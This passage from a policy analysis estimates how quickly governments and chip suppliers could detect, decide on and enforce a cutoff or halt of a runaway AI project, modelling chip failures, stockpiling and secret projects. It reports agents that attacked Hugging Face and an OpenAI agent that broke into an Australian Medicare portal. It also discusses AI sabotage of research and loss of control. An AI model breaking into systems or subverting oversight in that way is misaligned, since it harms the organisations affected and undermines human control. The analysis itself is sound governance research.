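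Governments can avoid much of this trade-off if the first alarm doesn't commit them to an embargo. They could start the six months of deciding and negotiating when the alarm comes in month 6. By month 12 the suppliers would be ready to stop deliveries and would have the two high readings that the strictest trigger requires. The cutoff would still take effect in month 15, and most false alarms would waste only some diplomatic effort.

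### Indicators and who can see them

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators of how far companies have automated AI research and how this affects progress and human oversight. The table groups the indicators roughly by who could see them.

| Who could see them | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Outsiders, from public sources or tests of released models | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; tests for misaligned behaviour; the computation needed for a given performance; the number of researchers |
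| Governments, through confidential reports | AI's role in high-stakes decisions; attempts by AI to subvert research; how companies divide their computing power; the share of research spending that goes on computing power |
| Mainly the companies | How researchers spend their time; staff estimates of productivity; defects in AI-generated work; what AI may do without approval; tests of whether oversight catches sabotage |

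The indicator closest to D is the computation needed to reach a given performance, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues define as a year-to-year change. The accelerating project would have grown 13-fold before the first annual figure appeared, and a response that began then would take effect in month 21. Outsiders can also estimate this indicator only for models they can test, which excludes the internal systems that matter most.

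An earlier sign could be a company shifting computing power towards its own internal use of AI. Outsiders can roughly estimate how companies use their chips, but governments would get better figures from confidential reports. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that these reports might give industry-wide totals. Totals would be a poor way to detect a single runaway project, because they can hide one company pulling ahead of the rest.

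No indicator is reliable by itself. Benchmark scores don't capture the messier parts of research, and companies may publish only their good results. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading several indicators together.

### Two incidents from 2026

AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. OpenAI disclosed this publicly in late July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*.

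Another incident took much longer to come to light. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later, on 10 September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*.

According to government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. OpenAI therefore took at most 55 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. OpenAI emailed its report to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours later. After a weekend, they confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office was told on 19 September, three months after the breach.

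The 29-day delay is a real example of waiting for certainty. According to Bot Mutiny's blog post *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company found the breach while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face attack. Without that attack, detection might have taken longer.

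Both incidents probably make detection look too easy. A break-in has a date and leaves traces on somebody else's computers, whereas faster research may leave none. OpenAI also investigated itself and reported what it found, which a project seeking a decisive advantage would have little reason to do. Finally, both incidents were eventually discovered, and including any that remain hidden would make the typical delay longer.

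### From warning to decision

One author proposes the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as the model for an emergency pause in AI development. The crisis lasted thirteen days, and a group of about fifteen people made the main decisions. The proposal allows two to four weeks for a first American-Chinese deal, which would rely mostly on executive powers and on familiar methods such as satellites, spies and inspections. That deal would give the two countries about three months to negotiate a more durable one.

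The thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis are a reasonable lower value for the time a decision takes, but they leave out detection. Soviet missiles had begun to arrive in Cuba about five weeks before President Kennedy saw photographs of the sites. The photographs showed a weapon that his advisers understood, and he had a navy ready to blockade the island. A disputed estimate of research productivity would be much less persuasive than those photographs.

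Recent AI policy has moved more slowly. In 2026, 63 days passed between a staff letter on pacing AI development, on 28 July, and the White House accord of 29 September. President Trump and six technology companies signed the accord, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force, so the 63 days measure how long it took to get voluntary promises, and a binding restriction could take longer. The letter may not have caused the accord, and a modeller who started from another event would get a different number.

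A government can act quickly if it already has the legal power and has decided to act. On 16 November 2026, the US Commerce Department released a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting large amounts of advanced American computing power in other countries. The rule took effect three days later, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department invited comments for 60 days after publication instead of waiting for them before putting the rule into effect.

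However, three days is only the last part of the process. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) calls the rule "long-awaited", and it came 49 months after the first American chip controls (own calculation). Companies with existing arrangements also get a 90-day transition period, which delays the rule's full effect, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A government facing a runaway project would presumably move faster, but it would still need to notice such gaps before closing them.

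### Getting other governments to act

The closest precedent for a joint cutoff took most of a year. The United States introduced its controls in October 2022. Japan's restrictions on chipmaking equipment took effect about nine months later, in July 2023, and the Dutch ones about eleven months later, in September. Part of each interval belongs to the decision stage, because Japan and the Netherlands had to make their own decisions. But the three countries were close allies, which should have made agreement easier.

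Talks between the United States and China show how slowly rivals may move even when both want an agreement:

- **21 September 2026:** China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that the two sides had discussed AI ahead of a summit in Washington.
- **Late September:** Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.
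- **10 November:** US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides had agreed to establish the channel, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.
- **19 November:** Another summit, in Shenzhen, produced a promise of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

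Bessent also said that the leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). So the two governments agreed on a principle within eight weeks, but apparently not on how the channel would work. Before the Shenzhen summit, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* was still asking what would count as an incident and who would be at each end of the line. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution called an AI arms control treaty very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Even when governments want a treaty, it can take years. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to enter into force.

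Verification can cause further delay. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) concludes that most methods for checking compliance need years of research before anyone can use them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues think that governments could verify rules about data-centre computation after a few years of serious effort. They say only "maybe" to whether five years of such work would be enough for a joint system to detect and respond to AI emergencies.

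A supplier cutoff doesn't need all of these years of research, which matter more for a lasting treaty. It is easier for suppliers to check that nobody is shipping chips than for rival governments to check what each other's chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart say the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor, and that inspectors could start visiting data centres and counting chips immediately if governments let them in.

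### Could AI speed up institutions?

If AI speeds up research, it might also help governments respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice before an intelligence explosion begins, and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use. It predicts that AI advisers will help, perhaps significantly, but that human thinking speed and institutional schedules will still limit good decisions.

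The paper illustrates the problem with a hypothetical twentieth century that runs at ten times its actual speed. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier.

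The Australian case supports both sides. AI monitoring might have found the breach within a day instead of 55, and even simple software could have alerted staff to the email immediately. But OpenAI could have sent a preliminary warning at any time during the 29 days, and faster analysis doesn't make a company more willing to share bad news. In the American-Chinese talks, much of the delay came from waiting for the next summit.

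Suppose AI does a share a of the work k times faster. The time needed then falls to

(1 − a) + a/k

of what it was. In the running example, detection, decision and coordination take nine months. If AI does half of that work ten times faster, they take about five, and the whole lag falls from twelve months to eight. The margin before the 17.7-month deadline grows from 5.7 months to 9.8. However fast the AI is, the other half of the work still takes four and a half months (own calculation).

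AI tools could help substantially, especially with detection. But governments can't count on having them in time, because the leading project would have the best systems first and might even be the company selling them to governments. Chan, Padarath and colleagues add that rapid AI progress could draw political attention and speed up reform, but could also push officials into hasty, unenforceable rules.

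### A range for each stage

The low values in the final table assume a cooperative company, a government that treats the warning as an emergency, and a few suppliers willing to act together. The middle values use the most sensitive of the three triggers, as well as the 63 days before the White House accord and the nine months before Japan's controls took effect. The high values mostly come from ordinary policymaking, which may be a poor guide to a crisis. All these values are rough because each rests on one or two cases.

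With three months for depletion, as in the running example, the low values give a total lag of 5.5 months, short enough to meet either version of the deadline. The middle values give 20 months, which is 25 months early if every doubling takes 4.5 months but more than two months late if the project accelerates. The high value for either the decision or coordination alone would exceed the 45-month deadline.

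The nine months that the running example allows for the three stages therefore look optimistic. In the middle case, governments could save the most time by agreeing on an embargo in advance. This would remove the nine months for coordination and cut the lag from 20 months to 11, which is early enough even if the project accelerates (own calculation).

| Stage | Low (months) | Middle (months) | High (months) | Basis for the values |
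|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1 | 6 | 12 | Hugging Face attack, plus time to warn officials; second quarterly reading; annual reporting |
| Decision | 0.5 | 2 | 48 | Cuban missile crisis; White House accord; rule on remote access to chips |
| Coordination | 1 | 9 | 60 | Proposed emergency deal; Japanese export controls; Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| Sum of the three | 2.5 | 17 | 120 | Assumes that no stages overlap |

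## How long can a project run on the chips it already has?

The running example allows three months for depletion, the last of the four delays. An embargo on new chips alone would take much longer to work, because the data centres would still have power, cooling and staff, and the chips already in them would keep running until they broke.

### The stock equation

Suppose a project has H₀ chips when deliveries stop and loses a fraction δ of the remaining ones each year. After t years it has

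H(t) = H₀ × (1 − δ)^t.

What the project can do with these chips also depends on its software, so the quantity to follow is effective compute, C. Let h be the hardware's half-life, the time it takes for half the chips to fail, and D the software's doubling time, as before. Then

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(t/D − t/h).

Better software doubles effective compute, C, every D, and chip failures halve it every h. C therefore falls only if h is shorter than D, meaning that half the chips fail before software efficiency doubles.

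If 10 per cent of the remaining chips fail each year, half will be gone after 6.6 years. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, it will be 6.3 times as high after the first year. With 90 per cent of the chips still working, effective compute will then be about 5.7 times its level at the cutoff. If the software stopped improving at the cutoff, effective compute would instead be 0.9 times that level. For effective compute to fall despite the software gains, the project would have to lose more than 84 per cent of its chips every year (own calculation, as are the other projections in this section).

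Software would probably improve more slowly without new chips, but effective compute could keep growing even if that slowdown were large. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, effective compute grows as long as software efficiency doubles at least every 6.6 years. The equation also leaves out the effect of chip failures on automated research. If research slows in proportion to the number of working chips, effective compute grows 5.2-fold in the first year instead of 5.7-fold.

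Software efficiency probably won't reach a ceiling soon enough to give outside pressure time to arrive. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates, with wide uncertainty, that efficiency could improve by about 12 orders of magnitude before it reaches physical limits. That is about 40 doublings, and the running example needs ten.

Acceleration makes the half-life condition even harder to meet. In the accelerating version of the example, deliveries stop in month 9, when the next doubling takes only 2.4 months. After that, chip failures delay the tenth doubling by about two weeks, from month 17.7 to 18.2.

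### How often AI chips fail

The frequent failures reported from large clusters are interruptions to training, so they can make AI chips look more fragile than they are. Most projects use GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel. Training usually requires every GPU to work at the same time, so a fault in one stops all the others. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), most of them researchers at Meta, expect a cluster of that size to have a failure every 18 minutes.

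Hardware caused 78 per cent of the interruptions in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs. Memory faults were the most common cause, and others included network cables and storage drives with a firmware bug.

Many of the affected machines soon work again. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7 per cent of failures, and a study of 256 GPUs in which restarting could resolve 73 per cent. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of a 1,168-GPU system at the University of Illinois, whose GPU servers were available 99.5 per cent of the time. Several kinds of fault needed only a reset or a reboot, and the chips have spare rows of memory to replace faulty ones.

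Figures on permanent losses are harder to find. One of the longest records comes from Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. *SSH-Net* (2026) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, of which 4,220 had a first serious fault in almost seven years, or about 3.5 per cent a year if all of them ran for the whole period. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites much higher hardware failure rates from IBM, of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor.

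The table treats every failure as the permanent loss of one chip. That is too pessimistic in normal times, but less so if the embargo also stops repairs and spare parts. The last column assumes that software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months.

| Basis for the failure rate | Chips lost in a year | Half-life | Effective compute after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan, first serious faults | 3.5% | 20 years | 6.1 times |
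| Assumed rate | 10% | 6.6 years | 5.7 times |
| IBM, 2% a month | 22% | 2.9 years | 5.0 times |
| Meta, a failure every 18 minutes | 25% | 2.4 years | 4.7 times |
| IBM, 5% a month | 46% | 1.1 years | 3.4 times |
| Rate needed to cancel software growth | 84% | 4.5 months | 1.0 times |

Even at the highest reported failure rate, the chips' half-life is three times the software's doubling time. The Titan rate may be too low for current chips, which use more power. *Leto* also cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU as the older A100, perhaps because it has more memory.

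Better software can also offset chip failures directly. Salpekar and colleagues developed a method that lets most of a cluster keep training while the faulty part restarts. At about 100,000 GPUs, it raises the share of time spent on useful training from 44 to 80 per cent. A project that introduced such a method after the cutoff would get 1.8 times as much training from the same chips, which would make up for more than five years of chip failures at 10 per cent a year.

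### Do chips last only three years?

Tully (2026), in *The hidden menace behind Big Tech’s AI arms race*, reports an investor's warning that AI hardware can be worthless in as little as three years. The warning is about economic value. Companies often retire working chips because newer ones do more with the same electricity, but a project under embargo can't buy newer ones and has good reason to keep the old ones running.

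Others claim that heavily used GPUs physically last three years at most. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, traces this claim to an anonymous Google engineer quoted in an investor's social media post. However, Google has said that it had eight-year-old AI chips running at full load. In February 2026, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the business had never retired a server with A100s, which Nvidia began making in 2020. These are companies' statements about their own equipment, but they are better evidence than the anonymous quotation.

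Even if chips lasted only three years, the project would keep most of them for two years after deliveries stop, because most of them are new. If the stock has been tripling every year, two thirds of it is less than a year old at the cutoff. If every chip fails exactly three years after installation, that two thirds would still work two years after the cutoff, and those remaining chips would fail during the third year.

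In the running example, the last chip would then fail in month 45. With constant doublings, the deadline is also month 45, and the shortage of chips in the final year would delay the project past it, so the embargo would succeed. If the project accelerates, it finishes more than two years before its last chips fail. If chips lasted six years, the embargo would be too late in both cases.

### Spares and late arrivals

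The working stock may grow after the embargo begins, as the project installs chips it has already received. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are ready for installation, and notes that bringing them online can take additional time. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. If a project growing at that rate needs three months to install new chips, its working stock rises by 41 per cent after the last delivery. If 10 per cent of the chips then fail each year, the stock would take more than three years to fall back to its level on the day of the cutoff.

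Large clusters also need spare machines for ordinary operation. Cui and colleagues estimate that covering GPU failures at larger scales would take 5 to 20 per cent more hardware than the work requires. If 10 per cent of GPUs failed permanently each year, a reserve of that size could replace them for about 6 to 21 months, or for less time if some of the spares were covering temporary faults.

### What a project loses when nothing breaks

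An embargo still hurts AI companies because they depend on rapid growth in their hardware. A company that planned to quadruple its chips every year has a quarter of the planned number one year after the cutoff and a sixteenth after two years, even if none of its chips fails. If software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the company's effective compute grows 6.3-fold in the first year instead of 25-fold.

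The loss is somewhat smaller at the industry's average growth rate. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that total AI computing capacity had grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth over the latest year at 2.6-fold. A buyer that planned to grow at that rate but received no chips for a year would have 38 per cent of the hardware it had planned.

The shortfall also widens quickly because deliveries are growing. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI, so each quarter of missed deliveries adds more to the shortfall than the last.

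Much of this loss is relative to other buyers. A rival that started with the same hardware and could still buy chips at the old rate would have four times as much after a year. This gap helps suppliers if a decisive advantage depends on how far the project is ahead of everyone else, since others keep adding chips. It helps much less if the project needs only a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to threaten a power grid.

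### Stockpiling before a cutoff

If suppliers announce an embargo in advance, the project can buy more chips before it begins. Suppose a project whose stock of chips grows fourfold a year learns of the plan when suppliers begin their four months of coordination, and doubles its purchases until the embargo starts. It then has 37 per cent more chips than it would otherwise have had. If 10 per cent of chips fail each year, the surplus lasts about three years.

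The project might not be able to double its orders, because demand for AI chips already exceeds supply. The American export controls of October 2023 offer a rough test. They banned the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 32,000 H800s in the second quarter of 2023 and 57,000 in the third, just before the ban. Sales of H100s and H200s rose by almost the same proportion, so the increase may have come from Nvidia having more chips to sell rather than from hoarding.

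Hoarded chips might also reveal the project, but chips in a warehouse use no electricity, so they are easier to hide than the largest AI data centres, which Epoch AI tracks by name. Epoch AI also uses customs records to estimate how much AI computing power ends up in each country, but national totals don't show who bought the chips. Most of the ranges in its sales estimates extend about 1.5-fold in either direction, so a surplus of 37 per cent would be within the margin of error.

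Suppliers know much more than outside researchers because they have the order books. They could limit every customer to its usual orders while they negotiate, which would prevent most of the hoarding without revealing which project worries them. This works only if the cloud companies and resellers that buy the chips also report who uses them.

Another reply is that hoarded chips lose value. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 2.3 times as much computing power when spent on Nvidia's GB300 as on H100s or H200s. It also estimates that older generations of Nvidia chips tend to provide less than half of the company's total installed computing power about four years after their introduction. A project that hoards too early therefore wastes a lot of money if the embargo never comes. If it does come, the old chips still run as fast as they did when bought, and obsolescence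 over four years hardly matters to a project that expects to finish within two.

### Supplies that run out in days

A data centre that loses a supply it can't do without has to stop, however many chips it has. The depletion time is therefore set by whichever essential supply runs out first:

depletion = the smallest value of (stock ÷ daily use) among the essential supplies.

Electricity is the clearest case, because most data centres store only enough for minutes and then rely on diesel generators, whose fuel typically lasts a day or a few days. At a quarter of a litre per kilowatt-hour, a site that uses one gigawatt would burn about six million litres of diesel a day, or about 170 road tankers, so even a wealthy project would struggle to store enough for months. Cooling water can run out just as quickly at sites that depend on evaporation. Filters, coolant and replacement pumps might last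 for weeks or months.

The total lag in the running example depends heavily on what suppliers cut off. If they cut off electricity and the backup fuel lasts two days, the lag is just over nine months. If they cut off only chips and wait until half of the project's existing chips have failed, the lag is 88 months, almost twice the 45-month deadline. The original three months for depletion would fit a shortage of some replacement part better than a chip embargo.

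A project can lose rented chips even faster than fuel, because the data centre's owner could lock it out within hours, though someone else could still use the chips. Epoch AI, for example, lists Anthropic as the user of Colossus 1, a data centre that SpaceXAI owns.

Foreign suppliers usually control chips and spare parts, but a project's existing stock runs down slowly. Local companies and the host country's government mostly control electricity, water and access to the data centre. A coalition that includes this government could stop the project in days, but a coalition without it may have to wait for the chips to fail.

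## Is slowing a project enough, or must it be stopped?

A response can slow a project without stopping it. A power limit might shut down only some of the project's data centres, and chips installed before an embargo keep working for years. How much a partial measure helps depends on how much it slows the project and how early it begins.

### How much time a slowdown buys

Let f be the pace of progress under the measure, as a fraction of what it would otherwise have been. If the measure takes effect in month L, the project still has T − L months of normal progress ahead of it. At the reduced pace this takes (T − L)/f months, so the new deadline is

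L + (T − L)/f.

The formula holds for every growth curve. At a constant fraction f of the normal pace, each small gain in capability takes 1/f times as long, so the total time to the finish line is also 1/f times as long.

In the accelerating version of the running example, the deadline is 17.7 months. Halving the pace doubles the time left, so doing it in month 3 delays the deadline by 14.7 months, while doing it in month 15 delays it by only 2.7. The table shows the new deadline for other cases (own calculation, like all results for the running example in this section).

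| Pace under the measure | Starts in month 6 | Starts in month 12 | Starts in month 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of normal | month 22 | month 20 | month 18 |
| 50% | month 29 | month 23 | month 19 |
| 25% | month 53 | month 35 | month 23 |
| 10% | month 123 | month 69 | month 33 |

A six-month halt gains six months whenever it starts, if the project resumes exactly where it stopped. In month 16, that is slightly more than suppliers would gain by permanently cutting the project's pace to a quarter. In month 6, the same cut would gain almost three years.

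### A weak early measure can rescue a late halt

Suppose a full halt takes 24 months to arrange because many governments have to agree. That alone would be too late, since the project reaches its finish line of 1,024-fold growth in month 17.7. Now suppose one government also halves the project's pace from month 6. By month 24 the project has had six months at full pace and 18 at half pace, or 15 months of full-pace progress. It has grown only 54-fold, and the halt arrives 5.4 months before the slowed project would finish.

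If the weak measure starts in month L₁ and the halt in month L₂, the halt arrives in time if

L₁ + f(L₂ − L₁) < T.

For a halt in month 24 to arrive in time, a measure that starts in month 6 has to cut the pace to less than 65 per cent of normal. A measure that halves the pace has to start before about month 11. Neither seems impossible for a single government that hosts the data centres, and it could act while wider negotiations continue.

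A slowdown could make the problem look less urgent. If halving the pace led governments to negotiate for another six months, they would lose the whole margin.

### What pace would a cutoff leave?

Switching off chips the project already has comes closest to a constant f. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* cites an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By the same relationship, a project that lost nine tenths of its chips would continue at a fifth of its pace, and one that lost half would continue at about 62 per cent. If it lost half from month 6, the 24-month halt would arrive with about a month to spare.

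An embargo on new chips has a less certain effect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect METR's time horizon. It uses the same kind of growth equation for software as Chan and colleagues, but the input to research is computing power for experiments instead of labour.

In this model, the time horizon depends on training computation multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency settles into growth at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental computing power. If training and experiments use constant shares of the total, then

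growth of the horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power,

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective training computation rises by 1 per cent. The horizon and OpenAI's computing power both grew at roughly steady rates up to 2025, which implies that ε was constant. Halving the growth of computing power would therefore halve the growth of the horizon.

To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in one family share training methods, so differences between them mostly reflect computation. The horizon rose with computation at a similar rate in both families, with ε at about 0.45, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. Results from only two families are limited support.

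The forecast combines OpenAI's past computing power, estimated partly from its tax filings, with the company's spending plans up to 2030. Under those plans, growth in computing power slows from about 2028. On the simple trend, AI would reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2029. The slowdown would delay this to 2033, and would delay the same horizon at 80 per cent reliability by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate. If more computation also brings diminishing returns, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

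These delays come from slower growth in computing power, and an embargo would stop that growth. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's staff kept growing, halving the growth of computing power would reduce the horizon's growth by about 45 per cent. By the same calculation, freezing computing power would eventually reduce the horizon's growth by about 90 per cent, which puts f near 0.1.

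But the model assumes that automated researchers can't make up for missing experiments, so it rules out a loop that runs on software alone. It estimates the effect of a cutoff if research depends on computing power, but it doesn't test whether research does. Whitfill and Wu's estimates of how easily labour replaces computing power support opposite answers to that question.

The deadline for outside pressure depends heavily on whether slowing the project is enough. Suppose the project's hardware grows until a chip embargo and then stays fixed, and the project follows the accelerating curve up to that point. If experiments need no extra chips, the embargo has no effect. If computing power and labour have equal weight in research, each doubling after the embargo takes 24 per cent longer than the one before, so progress slows instead of accelerating. If research depends entirely on computing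 power, each doubling takes about twice as long as the last.

| Embargo freezes hardware in | Deadline if research needs no extra chips | Deadline if chips and labour have equal weight | Deadline if research depends entirely on chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | month 17.7 | month 93 | 172 years |
| Month 9 | month 17.7 | month 61 | 67 years |
| Month 12 | month 17.7 | month 37 | 19 years |
| Month 15 | month 17.7 | month 22 | month 43 |

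The figures in years mean only that progress would practically stop. Even in the most favourable case for suppliers, the slowdown is gradual. The project is still at full pace when its hardware stops growing. One doubling later it runs at 38 per cent of the pace it would otherwise have had at that level of capability, and two doublings later at 14 per cent. By month 15 the project is growing so fast that it can complete several doublings before the chip shortage slows it much.

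Suppliers can't safely assume that any one of these columns is correct. An embargo on new chips might stop the project or do nothing, while switching off existing chips slows it in either case.

### Projects that a halt misses

A full halt has to cover every project that could reach a decisive advantage on its own, including secret ones. The most detailed public attempt to model secret projects is part of *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the underlying view is that people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready.

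Under the plan, both countries trace their chips and move them to data centres that the other side can inspect. They restrict new algorithms but continue to add chips. In the mid-2030s they pause once AI matches top human experts, and use that AI to work on making more capable systems safe.

Most chips are easy to find because they sit in huge data centres, and customer records lead to many of the others. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says that the United States and China could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes an estimate for a secret Chinese project that starts diverting chips a year before the deal. The estimate, given with 80 per cent confidence, is that the project would obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power before the United States had clear evidence of it. The median is equivalent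 to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips and does not account for the chance that inspectors find the project later. The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029.

Smugglers have already moved chips on a similar scale. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents (median 660,000) reached China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. But evading one country's export controls is easier than hiding a working data centre from inspectors who can check both countries' records.

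A member of the Plan A team, commenting on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, says a secret project would have about one-thirtieth of the computing power that the leading companies had before the deal. The team gives it about a 10 per cent chance of reaching the level of top experts undetected before 2040. Astral Codex Ten reports that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

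The slowdown formula gives a similar answer for the running example. If a tenfold loss of computing power makes progress five times slower, a thirtyfold loss makes it about eleven times slower, and 17.7 months become 16 years. This similarity isn't independent confirmation, because the formula uses the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how much computing power affects the speed of progress.

The result also depends on when the deal begins. If the secret project has already completed five of its ten doublings, only 3.6 months of normal progress remain, which take it just over three years. *Additional research for Plan A* similarly warns that secret projects are much more worrying if the deal starts deep in an intelligence explosion. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before AI automates coding.

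The team says it is still substantially uncertain about secret projects and that its members had different intuitions. Critics have attacked the model from both sides. In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic thinks the plan overstates the danger, because hidden chips would mostly fail after about five years and spies would probably find the project. Evidence that chips can run for eight years weakens the argument about chip failure.

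The same critic would go further and dismantle the chip supply chain, an option that MIRI also considers in its draft treaty. A member of the team replies that dismantling it might be as good as Plan A or better, but would make a secret project with 100,000 chips matter more. Such a project has little advantage while legitimate projects keep advancing, but if everyone else stops, it might improve its algorithms tenfold or a hundredfold by 2040 and come within a few years of automating AI research.

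The critic answers that a secret AI would also have fewer resources in a world without large data centres and robot factories. So which plan is safer depends partly on whether a decisive advantage requires physical industry or only better software.

A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that inspection doesn't address the main danger, because people would lose control of millions of expert-level AI systems however closely they monitored them. If so, a pause at that level wouldn't prevent the outcome the deal is meant to delay.

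### Leaked methods

A secret project can't easily obtain more chips, but it can use better algorithms as soon as it learns about them. In the running example, a method that makes software ten times as efficient lets the project skip 3.3 doublings. If the secret project with a thirtieth of the computing power obtained such a method at the start, it would need less than six years instead of 16, because the doublings it would skip are the slowest.

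For this reason, Plan A relies on more chips, which are hard to steal, and limits progress in algorithms. But it also requires companies to publish their research so that nobody gains a hidden lead. *AI 2040*, a critique of the deal, imagines a company that comes close to continual learning, which would let an AI system keep acquiring skills while it works. Everyone would quickly hear about the discovery, which would be "a huge gift" to a secret project.

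One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement suggests restricting publication instead, as the United States has done with military radar research since the Second World War. A team member replies that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter points out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a very efficient method, each could use it without the other noticing.

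Regulators could also ban companies from using dangerous methods. The critic who would dismantle the supply chain doubts that this would slow progress more than twofold, because officials would struggle to recognise an important advance in time and persuade other countries to reverse it. In the running example, a twofold slowdown starting in month 6 moves the deadline to month 29. That could allow a late halt to come in time, but it is far less than the ten years that Plan A needs.

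### What happens when a halt ends

By the Plan A team's estimates, the deal is more likely to fail than a secret project is to succeed. The team gives the deal about a 50 per cent chance of dissolving or becoming seriously weaker before 2040. Astral Codex Ten compares the deal with arms control, where the START treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, but the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

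If the project resumes with the same chips and methods, the halt has only postponed the deadline. But under Plan A, hardware keeps growing while software stands still. Forethought estimates that total computing power would increase about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If every tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion five times as fast, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks if the plan collapsed in 2033 (25 times as fast) and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040 (about 600 times as fast).

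Ideas would accumulate too, because companies could keep studying algorithms that the deal bans them from using. A government that abandoned the deal could then apply all of them at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to set off explosive AI growth, so each would have more reason to fear that another was about to do so.

Suppose governments halt the running example's project in month 12, when it has 5.7 months of normal progress left. Three years later, it resumes at 25 times its former pace and finishes in about a week. The halt delays completion by about 30 months but leaves almost no time for another response once the project resumes.

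A commenter on *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* objects that researchers have to wait for experimental results, however many chips they have. This is a serious objection to the shortest figures. If each doubling takes at least a week, the project in the example needs at least six weeks to finish, but six weeks is still far too short for a response that takes a year.

Plan A tries to prevent a collapse by letting each country destroy the other's computing power. American data centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted permission from the other. Forethought doubts that a government could detect a violation and destroy the data centres within a few days. It doubts even more that a government would choose to, since the other country would do the same in return. To prevent a quick recovery,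 both would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy.

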